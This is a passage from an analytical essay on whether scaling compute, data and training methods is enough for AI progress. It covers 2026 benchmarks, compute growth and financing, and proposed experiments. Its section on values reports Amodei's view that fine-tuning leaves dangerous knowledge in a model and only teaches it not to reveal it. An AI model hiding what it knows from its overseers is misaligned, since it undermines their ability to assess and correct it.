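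This is strong evidence against the idea that models trained on human text can only rearrange what people have written. It is less relevant to Amodei's remaining doubt, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check. Progress fell short of the boldest forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario of very rapid AI development, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

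Some forecasts are easy to check and others are hard. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Anyone can grade those answers once the outcome is known. A conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, is much harder to grade, because the Democrats may lose, and if they win, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers don't yet know how well AI's skill at traditional questions carries over to conditional ones.

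Models are more clearly weak at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards applied to people. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the two newest leaders, and found that none met the standard for an employee. One small research organisation can't represent all office work, but its tasks require models to gather context and use tools, which most benchmarks leave out.

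Mollick (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He judges the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, because it still falls well behind in some areas. This is a lower bar than Amodei's country of geniuses. The leading models also have different strengths and weaknesses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Companies with broadly the same ingredients seem to produce models with somewhat different abilities, probably because they choose different data and rewards.

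### Who gets the credit

Unless we know what caused these successes, they fit all three views of progress. For example, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls Astra the first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme, and a looped network passes its signal through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI says it also invested heavily in pretraining, RL and alignment. Amodei could credit the compute and Hooker could credit the architecture, while someone who shares Sutskever's view could say that looping, or something OpenAI has kept secret, was one of the missing ideas.

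Todd attributes recent progress to four things: pretraining, RL, letting models compute for longer when they answer, and agent scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Amodei's lists cover the first two but have no clear place for the other two, or for several of Hooker's examples. So the listed ingredients may not have been enough even for the results of 2026, unless models could have achieved those results without scaffolding.

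If a developer greatly increased every ingredient and the model still couldn't do something that people do easily, the ingredients would not be sufficient at that scale. Success is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because developers nearly always change their methods at the same time.

### Values

The list is best read as an account of raw capability, since it doesn't determine what a capable model will try to do. Patel asked in 2023 whether any abilities would fail to emerge with scale, and Amodei answered that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge". He explained that predicting text teaches a model about the world but leaves open what it should value. For example, a better predictor will write more convincing continuations of both a doctor's letter to a patient and a swindler's letter to a victim. Both improvements lower the loss, which measures only how well the model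 predicts text.

Developers can add values through the objective, as they do with RLHF, but somebody still has to choose those values. Amodei said in 2023 that fine-tuning leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and only teaches it not to reveal that knowledge. He said he didn't know whether this was a fatal flaw.

This omission matters more if the listed ingredients are enough to produce capability. A company could then build a country of geniuses just by adding compute and data, even if no one had worked out how to make the geniuses trustworthy.

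### Chips, money and power

Compute is the first item on Amodei's 2026 list, but a company can't always add as much as it wants. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because together they used only about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's total triples, their combined share will reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

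After that, the leading companies can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that, even with better chips, quadrupling every year would then require total AI investment to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Just doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of what the world now produces, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

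In February, Amodei guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He expects AI to raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year but not to 300%, so he agrees that growth in compute must eventually slow.

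Borrowing doesn't seem to be limiting compute yet, at least for the biggest companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders put up nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of that, $34.5 billion was for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases, and about $15 billion was for data centres. The chip lenders agreed partly because Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders without that promise, who are also last in line for repayment, charged 8.5% interest, while most of the others charged 5.75%.

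The Information reaches the opposite conclusion in its account of a panel with executives from three cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describing capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. Both may be right, since a smaller company without Google or Broadcom behind it will find it harder to borrow. And lenders' willingness to lend $50 billion doesn't show that anyone will lend several trillion.

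Compute also has physical limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Data centres also need sites with permits and a large power connection, and these are scarce enough that Anthropic is using several developers at once to expand.

Serving customers uses compute that could otherwise go to training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Amodei told Patel that when demand exceeds a company's forecast, research gets less compute. Newer chips relieve some of the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

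Epoch AI expects that a slowdown in compute growth would not stop progress, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would improve, and researchers could still find better methods. But each further large increase in compute would take much longer. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years if compute quadruples annually, 6.6 years if it doubles, and 11 years if it grows by half. The ingredients might therefore be sufficient in principle but only in amounts that nobody can afford, in which case further progress would depend on better methods.

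### Testing sufficiency

The most direct test would be to freeze the methods. A developer would fix the architecture, optimizer, types of objective and scaffolding, then train a series of models with more compute, more data and more varied practice tasks. Before starting, it would name several things its current models can't do. If the larger models learned to do them, the listed ingredients would be enough for those abilities. If the models levelled off, and a new method then succeeded with the same compute and data, the list was missing something. No company is likely to do this at full size, because it would mean giving up two or three years of improvements. OpenAI could do a cheaper version by training an unlooped Astra on the same data with the same compute.

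Testing Amodei's comparison with evolution requires a different experiment. Researchers could invent skills that appear nowhere in the training data, such as an artificial language or an unfamiliar craft in a simulated workshop, and count how many examples people and models need to learn them. If larger models needed steadily fewer examples and approached the human number, that would support Amodei's view of what pretraining does. If the gap stayed the same size as models grew, that would suggest people have a better learning algorithm.

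An employer could test continual learning by giving a model and a new hire the same job for six months, with the same feedback from the same manager, and comparing how much each improves between the first month and the last. If only the person improved, Patel would be right that the model lacked something, and repeating the trial with a larger model of the same design would show whether scale can supply it. The model might still be the better worker if it started well ahead and stayed ahead, and Amodei would then be right that companies can earn a lot without continual learning.
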